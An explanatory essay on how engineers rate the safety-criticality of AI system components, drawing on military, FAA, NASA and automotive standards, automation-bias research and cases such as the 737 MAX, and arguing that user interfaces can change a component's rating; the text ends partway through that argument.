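# Identifying the safety-critical components of an AI system, including interfaces that encourage over-trust

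## Components, hazards and over-trust

Identifying the safety-critical components of an AI system means finding the parts of a working application that could contribute to serious harm and judging how much each could contribute. The practice comes from safety engineering, which developed around aircraft, weapons and nuclear plants. Its purpose is to focus testing and redesign on the parts where they matter most. An AI system here means the whole application as people use it, including its data sources, its model, the surrounding software, the screen, and the people who operate it or check its output. A component is any part of that system with its own function, such as a database or a clerk who checks answers.

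A user interface can be safety-critical because, if it makes a wrong answer look settled, the one person in a position to catch the mistake may never check for it. It is also the component people most easily leave off a list of safety-critical components, since it seems only to present the system's output.

### The application rather than the model

A language model is a program that produces text from patterns in a very large body of earlier text. Products seldom use a model on its own. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe models as parts of systems that also include other models, datasets, user interfaces and calls to other programs. They warn that issues different people each consider minor can add up to harm.

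An assistant that tells heating engineers how to service gas boilers would have roughly these parts. Most applications that use a language model have some version of each.

| Component | What it does | One way it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data input | Takes in the question, photographs and readings | The engineer picks the wrong boiler from a menu |
| Retrieval | Searches the manuals and passes extracts to the model | It returns an edition that the maker has replaced |
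| Model | Writes the answer | It swaps two pressure values |
| Tools | Carry out calculations, look-ups or orders | The calculator assumes the wrong unit |
| Filters | Block inputs or outputs that break a rule | They let through advice to bypass a safety valve |
| Screen | Shows the answer, its sources and any warnings | The warning sits below the visible part of the page |
| Human check | Compares the answer with something else before acting | The engineer has no manual in the van |
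| Logs | Record questions, answers and actions | They omit the manual's edition, so nobody can trace the error |

Suppose retrieval returns the old manual, the model quotes it accurately, and the screen shows no edition date. The engineer now has a wrong setting, and testing the model alone would not have revealed the problem.

The analyst partly chooses where the system ends. In the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to one method of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) advise drawing the boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. This puts the engineer inside the system, because a company can train its engineers and give them time to check, and leaves the householder outside. Several organisations may also share control. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a review of real incidents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025)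 gives the example of an insurer whose customer-service chatbot runs on OpenAI's model. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer and the customers are the users. Such an insurer can redesign the screen and the checking procedure even if it cannot alter the model.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish two approaches. "Downstream" safety, the engineering tradition, assesses a system in its setting, such as a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds. "Upstream" safety studies the most advanced models apart from any one application, for instance to find out whether a model could evade human control. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue strongly for the downstream view. For example, the text of a phishing email is just an ordinary email, and the malicious part is the linked web page,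 which the model never receives. However, their essay is mainly about misuse. It excludes over-reliance on flawed legal or medical advice, and accepts that studying models makes sense there. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some protective measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The reply seems right, and it is compatible with a component analysis, which lists the model as one of eight components.

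### Hazards, failures and critical parts

Harm is injury or loss to people, property or the environment. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. Engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, and perhaps not the distance to the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. "Brake failure" does not belong on a list of hazards because it names a cause inside one component. For the boiler assistant, the hazard is that the application gives an engineer a pressure setting above the boiler's safe limit, and "retrieval found the old manual" is a cause. Half the parts in the table could cause that hazard, which is a good reason to name it before looking for the components involved.

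"Failure" has a narrower meaning in engineering than in ordinary speech. A component fails when it does not perform its intended function, as defined by its requirements. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Both concepts are hard to apply to language models, because nobody can write down in advance the right answer to every question a user might type, and without a requirement, stated or assumed, there can be no failure. It may therefore be impossible to decide whether a model failed, even when it is quite easy to see that its answer helped to create a hazard.

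An unreliable component is one that often misses its requirements. A harmful output is a particular answer, image or action that contributes to harm. A safety-critical component is one whose errors could contribute to serious harm, or whose job is to prevent such harm, even if it has never failed.

Component failures and safety hazards can occur without each other. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes an AI camera that was supposed to follow the ball during a Scottish football club's broadcast in October 2020. It repeatedly mistook a referee's bald head for the ball, so fans missed the play. The Mars Polar Lander, by contrast, crashed even though its legs and software met their requirements. The legs produced spurious signals when they extended, which was normal and expected. The software interpreted these signals as touchdown, as its specification required,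 and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Something similar can happen with AI, even without a crash. Hoffmann describes a gunfire detector that Chicago's police adopted in 2016. An evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, double the earlier number, and officers then reached emergency callers more slowly. This delay didn't require a malfunction, because a limited number of officers had to cover the extra dispatches.

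*Engineering a Safer World* concludes from cases like the lander that safety is a property of the system and not of any component, so techniques that examine how each part might fail are unsuitable for safety analysis. If that is right, the term "safety-critical component" is questionable unless it means critical in a particular system. The same language model might be harmless in a pub quiz and critical in the boiler assistant. Criticality is how much harm a component can contribute to. It therefore depends on the severity of that harm and on the component's degree of control, which is how directly it causes or prevents a hazard given whatever else could stop it. Engineers have several scales for rating severity and control together. The book's objection does rule out rating a component by its own error rate alone.

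### What counts as harm

CSET's framework, which Hoffmann and Frase set out after annotating about 100 incidents, breaks AI harm into four elements: an entity, such as a person, a company or a natural environment; a harm event that the entity experiences, or a harm issue, where harm could reasonably have happened but did not; an AI system; and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm would not have occurred without its behaviour. In an example from a shorter CSET guide, a child dials a random number on a phone and runs up a bill. The phone may contain an AI assistant, but the assistant has nothing to do with the harm.

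The link test is too strict for a component analysis. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase don't class this as AI harm, because the train's AI played no part. That makes sense for a database of AI incidents, but someone responsible for the whole system would still want the brake procedure on the list. Similarly, if the boiler assistant's model gives the right pressure but the screen cuts off the last digit, the householder is in as much danger as if the model had been wrong.

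In an example from the same framework, a self-driving car fails to recognise a red light. If the car injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, and if the street is empty, it is a less urgent harm issue. The component and its error are the same in all three cases, so the component has to be rated by the harm its error could cause, whether or not anyone was in the road.

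People disagree about what "injury or loss" should cover. According to *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), system safety has for decades dealt with physical harm to people and property, and more recently to the environment. Physical harm is comparatively easy to observe and measure, and hardly anyone disputes that it is bad. Government bodies and research institutes have since called for a broader definition. The UK's AI Safety Institute, for example, has counted influence on democracy and systemic discrimination as safety issues. Others think this makes the word "safety" meaningless. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI summit stretched "safety" to "pretty much all values under the sun".

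Fearnley and colleagues want to add psychological harm and leave out systemic harm, meaning wide, slow damage to communities and institutions. They leave out systemic harm largely for practical reasons, since it depends on politics, culture and economics, and existing methods cannot identify or rate its risk. As a precedent for including psychological harm, they cite the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, which defines harm as physical or psychological. Their threshold is low enough to count passing frustration as well as mental illness, and a later judgement determines which risks are acceptable. Nearly every chatbot frustrates somebody, so their approach relies heavily on that later judgement.

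Other definitions are looser. Leveson and Thomas let an analysis cover any loss that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, including loss of customer satisfaction. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates reported incidents by severity, started from CSET's categories and added psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and "epistemic" harm, roughly damage to what people know and believe. Agreement gets harder as the list of harms grows. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms than about tangible ones, and people disagree even about the football camera, since some would say that the referee or the fans suffered distress.

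The choice of which losses count determines which components get rated. In 2018 journalists discovered that the Dutch tax authority, using a risk-prediction system, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. The authority stopped their payments and pushed many into debt. If only physical injury counts, no part of that system needs a rating. If financial loss counts, the prediction model and the step that cut off payments need one. If unequal treatment counts, so does the nationality data, because the model treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk. Leveson and Thomas sensibly recommend that stakeholders name the losses before the analysis begins and that analysts write down any they exclude.

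### Trust, reliance and the screen

A human check protects nobody if the person does not really check. Research on this problem predates language models by decades and distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a standard review, treats it as a person's expectation that an agent, which may be a machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. It comes in degrees. For example, an engineer might use the assistant's answer only as a hint, or check the pressure figure and accept the rest unchecked.

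Over-trust is more trust than the system's reliability on the task warrants, and over-reliance is the behaviour that follows from it. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, also describes the opposite mismatch, in which a driver who distrusts a capable system keeps hold of the wheel and loses the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley's influential 1997 paper called over-reliance "misuse", but in AI policy that word nearly always means using a system to do harm on purpose.

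People can rely heavily on a system without trusting it. Hoffmann describes NarxCare, a tool that gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of opioid misuse. Many states require prescribers to consult it, and in some the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences follow the scores closely, and patients who need pain relief have gone without it. Changing the interface would not solve this problem, because the pressure to follow the scores comes from outside it.

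Automation bias is the tendency to follow wrong automated advice, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) credits Mosier and colleagues with naming the bias and dividing it into these two kinds of error. The first, an error of commission, can include abandoning a correct judgement for an incorrect automated one. In the second, an error of omission, the person takes the lack of a warning to mean that all is well.

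A British case appears to involve errors of commission on a large scale. A testing company used voice-recognition software to catch people who sat English tests on behalf of visa applicants. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings, which should have raised concern. Two members of staff had to agree before the company declared a test invalid, and they still did so for more than half. The government cancelled visas and began deportations. Hoffmann thinks automation bias was likely, but this is a retrospective interpretation, and it is unclear whether the reviewers had any training in comparing voices. Errors of omission are harder to illustrate because they leave little evidence. If the boiler assistant lists two faults and the boiler has three, nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look for the third.

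This suggests that the interface belongs on the list of components because it affects whether people catch errors, but the claim still needs testing. The relevant measure is the catch rate, the share of a system's errors that a person notices and stops before they cause harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that the boiler assistant gives 20 wrong settings in a thousand answers. If engineers catch 18 of them with one screen and 10 with another, five times as many errors get through with the second screen, even though the model is the same.

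Older accidents make the claim plausible. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with her bow doors open, and 193 people died. According to Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, the captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them, so he could only assume that someone had closed them. The cargo door of the DC-10 airliner could look properly shut from the outside when it was not. One such door opened over Ontario in 1972 without killing anyone, and another opened near Paris in 1974, killing 346 people. These accidents had many causes, and Leveson describes them partly to argue against singling one out. They show that a missing or misleading indicator can contribute to an accident, but not how much it contributed.

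Early evidence on AI also suggests that the interface affects whether people catch errors, with at least one exception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a systematic review of clinical decision software, which found that the way advice is presented and the effort users put into verifying it influence whether wrong advice leads to error. However, *Source-Dependent Deference* reports an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and found no difference in their accuracy. Some interface changes may therefore have no effect. If people caught the same share of errors whatever the interface looked like, it could be dropped from the list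 of safety-critical components, and a team would do better to spend its time on the model or on the pressures that keep people from disagreeing with it.

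## How engineers rate the criticality of software

For most physical parts, engineers estimate risk by combining how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. This works because parts of the same type have a history. If a company has sold 50,000 valves and 40 have jammed, the next batch will probably jam at a similar rate. Software rarely has a comparable history. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, explains that developers generally write software for one application, so engineers cannot estimate its reliability as they would for hardware. Software also doesn't wear out. A fault is present in every copy from the first day but has no effect until a particular input triggers it, so a program can run for years without trouble and then fail every time someone enters a certain date.

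The standard therefore rates software using degree of control instead of probability. The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2020), guidance from the US aviation regulator for companies that launch spacecraft, also combines severity with degree of control.

A high rating means that the software needs more analysis and testing, even if the design turns out to be acceptable. The rating does not measure risk, and an appendix to the military standard warns against confusing the two. Engineers can assign the rating before anyone has written code, when nobody could know how often the software will fail.

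AI weakens part of the original argument, because a team can measure an error rate by putting a thousand questions to the boiler assistant and counting the wrong answers. But that rate applies only to similar questions. It may be much higher if engineers start asking about older boilers, and it doesn't measure whether anyone notices the errors. It still seems better to start with severity and control, and to use the measured error rate later, when the team estimates how much risk remains.

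### The military standard's matrix

*MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), a conference talk on the then-new standard, describes the process in four steps. Analysts start with an identified hazard, judge how much control the software has over it, combine that judgement with the severity to get an index number, and check whether the team has done the work required for that number.

Severity has four categories. Meeting any one criterion is enough, and the standard also has criteria for environmental damage.

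| Severity | Injury or illness | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | One or more lost working days | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | No lost working day | Under $100,000 |

Under the standard, an item is safety-critical if it could contribute to a hazard in the top two categories, or if it is meant to guard against one. The thresholds can be adjusted. In the FAA's suggested version for space launches, hospitalizing one member of the public is enough for a "critical" rating, and financial loss is removed from the table.

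The next table combines the five control categories with the index number for each severity. A lower number means more work.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no opportunity for safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but independent safeguards have time to act; or displays information that needs an immediate response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
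| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, or supplies critical information, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Supplies information for decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

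The index determines the "level of rigor", meaning how deeply the team must analyse and test the software. Index 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing. A team may skip this work but must then record the software's contribution to risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 or low for index 4. The programme manager decides whether to pay for the work or make a formal case for accepting the risk.

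The top two rows of the catastrophic column both give index 1. So if software could kill someone, adding a single safeguard doesn't reduce the work. The team needs several independent safeguards before the index falls to 2.

An optional appendix suggests rating the risk that remains after the work is complete. The rating depends on how many barriers would still prevent the accident if the software went wrong. For a catastrophic or critical accident, the risk is high with no barriers, serious with one, medium with two and low with three. A barrier can be an interlock (a device that blocks an unsafe action) or something a person does, and the appendix counts the two equally. This seems to give human actions too much credit, because the main text of the same standard ranks warning devices fourth out of five kinds of safety measure and puts training and procedures last. It also advises against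 relying on training and procedures alone when the accident could be catastrophic or critical.

### Three AI functions in the matrix

Suppose an image-recognition model decides when a driverless delivery van brakes. If the model misses a pedestrian, someone could die, and nobody has time to step in. The severity is catastrophic and the control category is 1, so the index is 1.

Suppose a different model adjusts the burners of an industrial oven. The worst credible result is a burn that leaves a worker with a permanent partial disability, so the severity is critical. A separate thermostat cuts off the gas if the oven gets too hot, so the software is semi-autonomous. Together, these two ratings give the software an index of 2.

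The boiler assistant is harder to classify. A pressure setting above the safe limit could kill someone, so the severity is catastrophic. The assistant only supplies information, which suggests category 4 and index 3, but that category is for "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal or negligible harm. Category 3 covers safety-critical information if there are several independent safeguards. It would apply, and give index 2, if an engineer compared the answer with a printed manual and read a pressure gauge, and the boiler had a relief valve.

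An engineer with no manual in the van may not have enough safeguards for category 3. The information part of category 2 doesn't fit well either, because it describes a display that calls for an immediate, predetermined response, and a service visit is seldom that urgent. A cautious analyst would probably choose category 2 anyway, which gives index 1. (The FAA's guidance has a separate class, "critical informational", for errors that an operator could not readily see as errors.)

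The same assistant can therefore get index 1, 2 or 3, depending on what the engineer carries and how literally the analyst reads the definitions. Some of this variation is legitimate, since criticality depends on the whole system. But it also gives a team short of time a reason to write "the engineer checks the manual" in its assessment without finding out whether engineers do.

### Revisions for AI

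The 2012 standard has no separate scale for AI. Giving his personal views in an October 2023 talk, *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, Green (2023) said that the standard still contained no guidance on AI. He described a draft successor, MIL-STD-882F, that the US Air Force prepared in January 2021. Its cover letter called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking" and explained that software safety analysis had long assumed deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. The draft was to include an AI criticality matrix and index, but neither was finished.

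The Pentagon issued an amended version of the standard, Change 1, in September 2023. However, in *MIL-STD-882E*, a presentation from the Pentagon's systems engineering office, DeLuca and Vega (2024) connect that change with a plan to reduce civilian harm. By then a working group had listed 62 gaps in the standard but had not yet recommended whether to revise it, cancel it and adopt one from outside government, or replace parts of it. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists Change 1 as the current version, so 882F does not appear to have replaced it.

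According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a summary for defence purchasing staff, teams must assess hazards from AI and autonomy as part of system safety, but this requirement doesn't include a scale for rating them. The US Army office that certifies aviation and missile equipment as safe thinks the techniques and criteria need adapting for AI, according to DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a webinar announcement.

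Slides from the US Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR (2021), apply the existing control categories and criticality index to AI. Green describes another set of Navy guidelines, which has fourteen tasks across five stages, from requirements to testing. A team chooses tasks based on how much confidence it needs in the AI function.

### NASA, cars and the AI usage levels

NASA's *Determination of Safety-Critical Software*, a page in the agency's engineering handbook, begins with a yes-or-no decision. Software is safety-critical if it meets at least one of these criteria:

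- It causes or contributes to a hazardous condition or event.
- It controls or mitigates such a condition or event.
- It controls safety-critical functions.
- It mitigates damage if a hazardous condition or event occurs.
- It detects and reports a potentially hazardous state, and takes corrective action.

Under these criteria, the boiler assistant's retrieval, model and calculator all qualify because they could contribute to a wrong setting. The filter that blocks advice to bypass a safety valve qualifies because it mitigates a hazard. One of the handbook's questions for analysts is whether software processes or displays data that people use for safety-critical decisions, so the screen qualifies too. These criteria make it harder to exclude a component by claiming that somebody will catch its mistakes, although NASA does want analysts to consider independent protection when they define the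 hazard. But a yes-or-no test doesn't rank the components that qualify.

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an international standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, which rates a malfunction by three factors. Severity runs from no injuries (S0) to life-threatening or fatal ones (S3). Exposure, from E0 to E4, reflects how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, reflects whether the driver or other people could avoid the harm. C0 is for malfunctions that are controllable in general. The standard's guidance puts a malfunction in C1 if at least 99% of drivers could manage it, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could.

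Together these factors give a level from A to D, with D the strictest, or no special safety requirement. If a steering system could suddenly turn the car towards oncoming traffic, in a situation that arises on most journeys, severity and exposure are both at their highest. C3 then gives level D, C2 gives level C and C1 gives level B. Each step up in the assumed skill of drivers therefore lowers the level by one.

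The percentages at least make the assumption about people explicit, so a team can test it. Suppose 20 drivers face the malfunction in a simulator and all of them cope. This is weak evidence even for the 90% figure, because if only 86% of drivers in general could cope, all 20 would still succeed about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To support 99% with the same confidence, a team would need about 300 drivers and no failures. Few teams can do that for every malfunction, so the rating will often rest on judgement. Controllability is also harder to apply to the boiler assistant, because a wrong pressure setting looks just like a right one, whereas a driver can feel the car pull to one side.

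ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, classifies AI by its relationship to a safety function, meaning a function that keeps equipment in a safe state:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the working safety-related system, and able to make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of that system, but unable to make those decisions, for example if it only diagnoses faults |
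| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the system, with the same division over automatic decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Separated well enough to have no effect on it |

The report pairs these levels with three classes of technology. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. In class II, engineers can identify other methods to fill the gaps, but in class III they cannot. A large language model probably belongs in class III for most safety functions. If the boiler's relief valve is the safety function, the assistant is at level C, because its wrong answers could make the valve operate more often. This could be serious, because the assistant may be the engineer's only source for the setting. The usage levels help describe where AI sits in a design, but a team has to rate the severity of the harm separately.

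### A hard case: the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings from that sensor activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

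The US accident investigator, the NTSB, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had classed unintended activation in normal flight as "major", a rating below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, immediately counter it and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance.

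The NTSB does not define "immediate action" in seconds, and press reports seem to conflict on the number. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators faulted the assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* gives four seconds or less, and lists this as one of the factors behind the "major" rating. ThePrint reports that Boeing allowed one second for recognising the failure and three more for reacting, which probably explains the difference.

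Actual responses took much longer. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the condition as "catastrophic". According to ThePrint, the crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise and stop the problem. The committee reports that they had help from a third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit.

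Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the hazard in a simulator, but the simulated problem was easier than the one the crews faced. According to the NTSB, engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it but did not simulate the false sensor reading behind the movement. In the real flights, that reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to deal with several alarms at once, none of which indicated which procedure to carry out first. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that the Lion Air crew responded to the growing force on the control column, not to the activation of MCAS.

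The severity rating depended on the assumption about pilots. If pilots recover in time, the malfunction only adds to their workload, which is rated "major", but otherwise the plane crashes. The rating then determined how much checking was done. The Los Angeles Times reports that Boeing did not class the malfunctions as hazardous or catastrophic, so they did not get a more rigorous analysis, which could have revealed significant design problems.

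The military matrix might have handled MCAS better, although it did not apply to this civil aircraft. An analyst using it would rate severity by the crash and treat the pilots' response as a matter of control. The software would count as autonomous if the pilots could not intervene reliably, and semi-autonomous if they had time to intervene. Both categories give index 1 when the severity is catastrophic, so an optimistic assumption about reaction time would not have changed the index. To reach index 2, the analyst would have had to claim several independent safeguards, which is hard to do for software that acts on one sensor. This depends on the analyst rating severity before considering the pilots' response, because an analyst who had already assumed, as Boeing did, that the pilots would react in time would also have rated the severity too low.

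Even rating MCAS at index 1 might not have prevented the crashes. MCAS moved the stabiliser as its designers intended for the reading it received, so checking the code for errors would not have helped much. Analysing the requirements would have been more likely to help if someone had asked what else a false reading would do in the cockpit. The accidents had other causes too. In a report, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also blamed a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and weak oversight by the FAA.

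The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure before they assume pilots will respond correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop proper methods for checking such assumptions. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had reported that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019, but certification still did not require them.

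### Where AI fits badly

A language model can give a wrong answer even when every line of its code is correct. Its behaviour depends mainly on numbers set during training, often billions of them, and the code that runs it does much the same arithmetic whatever the question. This undermines the levels of rigour, because the only difference between index 1 and index 2 is the analysis of code, which reveals very little about a model. NASA's extra requirements for safety-critical software have the same weakness. They include tests that exercise 100% of the code and a limit of 15 on "cyclomatic complexity", roughly the number of separate paths through a piece of code, unless developers justify an exception in writing. One question about boilers might exercise nearly all the code that runs a model, but the test would reveal almost nothing about the model's next answer.

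It is also unclear what should count as a fault in an AI system. One method the FAA accepts for judging control is to count how many independent faults it takes to cause harm. If a single software fault is enough, the system is "zero fault tolerant". If a person must also make an independent mistake, it may be "single fault tolerant", which suggests a considerably safer system. But NAVAIR's slides describe AI as something designers expect to succeed "most of the time". Wrong answers are then a normal part of operation, and a system that needs one wrong answer and one human slip to cause harm may cause it fairly often.

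A person's failure to catch an error may not be independent of the error either. The probability that an error gets through is the probability of a wrong answer multiplied by the probability that the person misses it, given that it is wrong. If engineers miss 10% of obvious mistakes but half of plausible ones, an analyst who applies the 10% to every error could underestimate the number that get through by up to a factor of five. Using a second copy of the model as the checker has a similar weakness. NASA warns that redundant flight computers running the same software can fail in the same way for the same reason, and two copies of one model may well make the same mistake about a boiler.

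The military standard rates each software function separately, so it can handle a model with many uses. The boiler assistant's pressure answers can have index 1 while its help with invoices has index 5. The FAA lets a company exclude non-safety software if it isolates that software from the rest, and the isolation then becomes a safety requirement that the company must test. But nobody can isolate functions within a model that uses the same learned numbers for invoices and pressures. It therefore makes sense to give the model the rating of its most critical function in that application, while components that only handle invoices keep their less critical rating.

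Users can also give a model a new function by typing a new kind of question, and the control category can change while the software stays the same. If engineers stop carrying manuals because the assistant is quicker, the system loses one of the safeguards that justified category 3. The Department of Defense tells teams to reassess control categories when they build old software functions into a larger set of connected systems. A change in how people use an AI system seems an equally good reason to reassess them.

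### Treating everything as highly critical

Since so much depends on uncertain judgements about control, a team might prefer not to make them. The FAA allows a launch company to identify its most critical piece of software and then develop and test all the rest to the same standard, without rating each one. The agency warns that companies may find this approach "overly conservative".

The time wasted by reviewing every component strictly depends on how many are critical. Suppose, with invented figures, that the strictest review takes 20 days per component and the lightest takes 2. Reviewing eight components strictly takes 160 days. If only four need it, the team can finish in 88 days. If the team instead divided those 88 days equally, each component would get 11 days, and the four critical ones would get little more than half the review time they need. For the boiler assistant, the waste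 might be small because most of its parts could affect the pressure setting. A company with hundreds of components would need far more review time to get the same certainty.

AI adds a further difficulty, because the strictest treatment may not exist for it. If nobody can carry out a meaningful code analysis of the model, rating it highly critical doesn't make it safer. Under the military standard, someone would at least have to record a high risk because the work was incomplete, and decide whether to accept that risk.

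A reasonable compromise is to give every component the highest rating at first and lower that rating only on evidence. Showing that the invoice template is not safety-critical might take an afternoon. Lowering the boiler assistant's rating because engineers check its answers would require observing engineers at work, including what they do when an answer looks right but is wrong.

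## When a display counts as safety-critical

An information component, such as a display, acts only by telling a person something. It can do harm only by leading that person to do something dangerous or to leave out something necessary. The FAA's view is that such a component can still have enough control over events to be safety-critical. It expects launch companies to include software that displays safety data among the items they analyse. Its examples of errors to look for include faulty algorithms, sensors stuck at one value, and an unclear screen that leads an operator to a poor decision.

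### Errors that users can and cannot see

The FAA's 2020 guidance has two classes for components that could misinform an operator, in addition to its levels based on counting independent faults. A component is "informational" if a fault would produce information that is evidently wrong but could still cause harm if the operator missed the error. It is "critical informational" if the operator "could not readily perceive" that the information was wrong and might act on it with harmful results. A 2021 revision, which the FAA lists as active, keeps both definitions.

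As an invented example, suppose the correct burner pressure for a boiler is 12 millibars. If the boiler assistant answers 1,200, any heating engineer will notice the mistake. If it answers 17, which is correct for another boiler in the same range, the engineer has no reason to doubt it. The smaller error is more dangerous because the engineer is less likely to catch it. Since the same screen can show either figure, it makes sense to rate the screen by the serious error that is hardest to notice.

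The FAA's explanation of the two classes differs slightly from its definitions. Under the explanation, a component is informational if the operator could "independently and credibly detect and correct" the error. An engineer with the current manual in the van could detect the wrong 17 by looking it up, but would not readily perceive it as wrong. The screen is therefore critical informational under the definition, but might be only informational under the explanation. The word "credibly" probably makes it critical informational under both, because a check that engineers seldom carry out is not a credible way of detecting errors.

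The FAA does not rank these classes against the ones based on fault counts. Under its 2021 revision, a company that uses this method should first state which classes it will accept for which hazards. One of the agency's example rules is that a catastrophic hazard must require at least two further independent faults. A company could add a similar rule for information, such as that no critical informational screen may be an engineer's only source for a setting that could kill someone.

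### Time pressure and independent sources

The military standard, MIL-STD-882E, does not ask whether an error looks wrong. It places a display in a control category according to how urgently the operator must respond and what other safeguards and sources of information exist. Three screens that a heating engineer might use show the difference:

- A carbon monoxide warning tells the engineer to shut off the gas at once. This is category 2, because the engineer must take a predetermined action immediately and a missing or late warning would allow the accident.
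- A page of exhaust-gas readings helps the engineer decide whether a boiler is safe to leave running. This is category 3 if the engineer also has a handheld analyser, a separate alarm and enough time to use them.
- A reminder shows when the next routine service is due. This is category 4 if nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident.

If the worst result is a death, these categories get criticality indexes of 1, 2 and 3. An older NASA scale, which the FAA reproduces, also ranks information close to control. Its two middle levels each include both software that controls a hazard and software that generates safety data for a human operator. Only the top level, for autonomous control, has no equivalent for software that provides information.

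The FAA's classes and the military categories overlap, because people are less likely to detect an error when they have no time or nothing to compare an answer with. But an analyst who uses only one system can miss a problem that the other would reveal. An analyst using the military categories might count a printed manual as a safeguard even though the wrong answer looks so ordinary that nobody opens it. An analyst using the FAA's classes might call an absurd reading merely informational even though the operator has two seconds to work out the true one. It therefore seems sensible to ask both sets of questions about any screen that could contribute to serious harm.

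### How an interface can change the rating

The case for including interface design in a criticality rating has three steps:

1. The rating of an information component depends on whether its user can detect its errors.
2. Interface design affects whether the user can detect them.
3. Interface design can therefore change the rating while the model stays the same.

The first step is needed because wrong information does harm only if someone acts on it. A user who catches the error can prevent the harm, so the component has more influence over the outcome when the user is less likely to catch it. The severity of the harm also matters, as does whether the user can correct the error in time.

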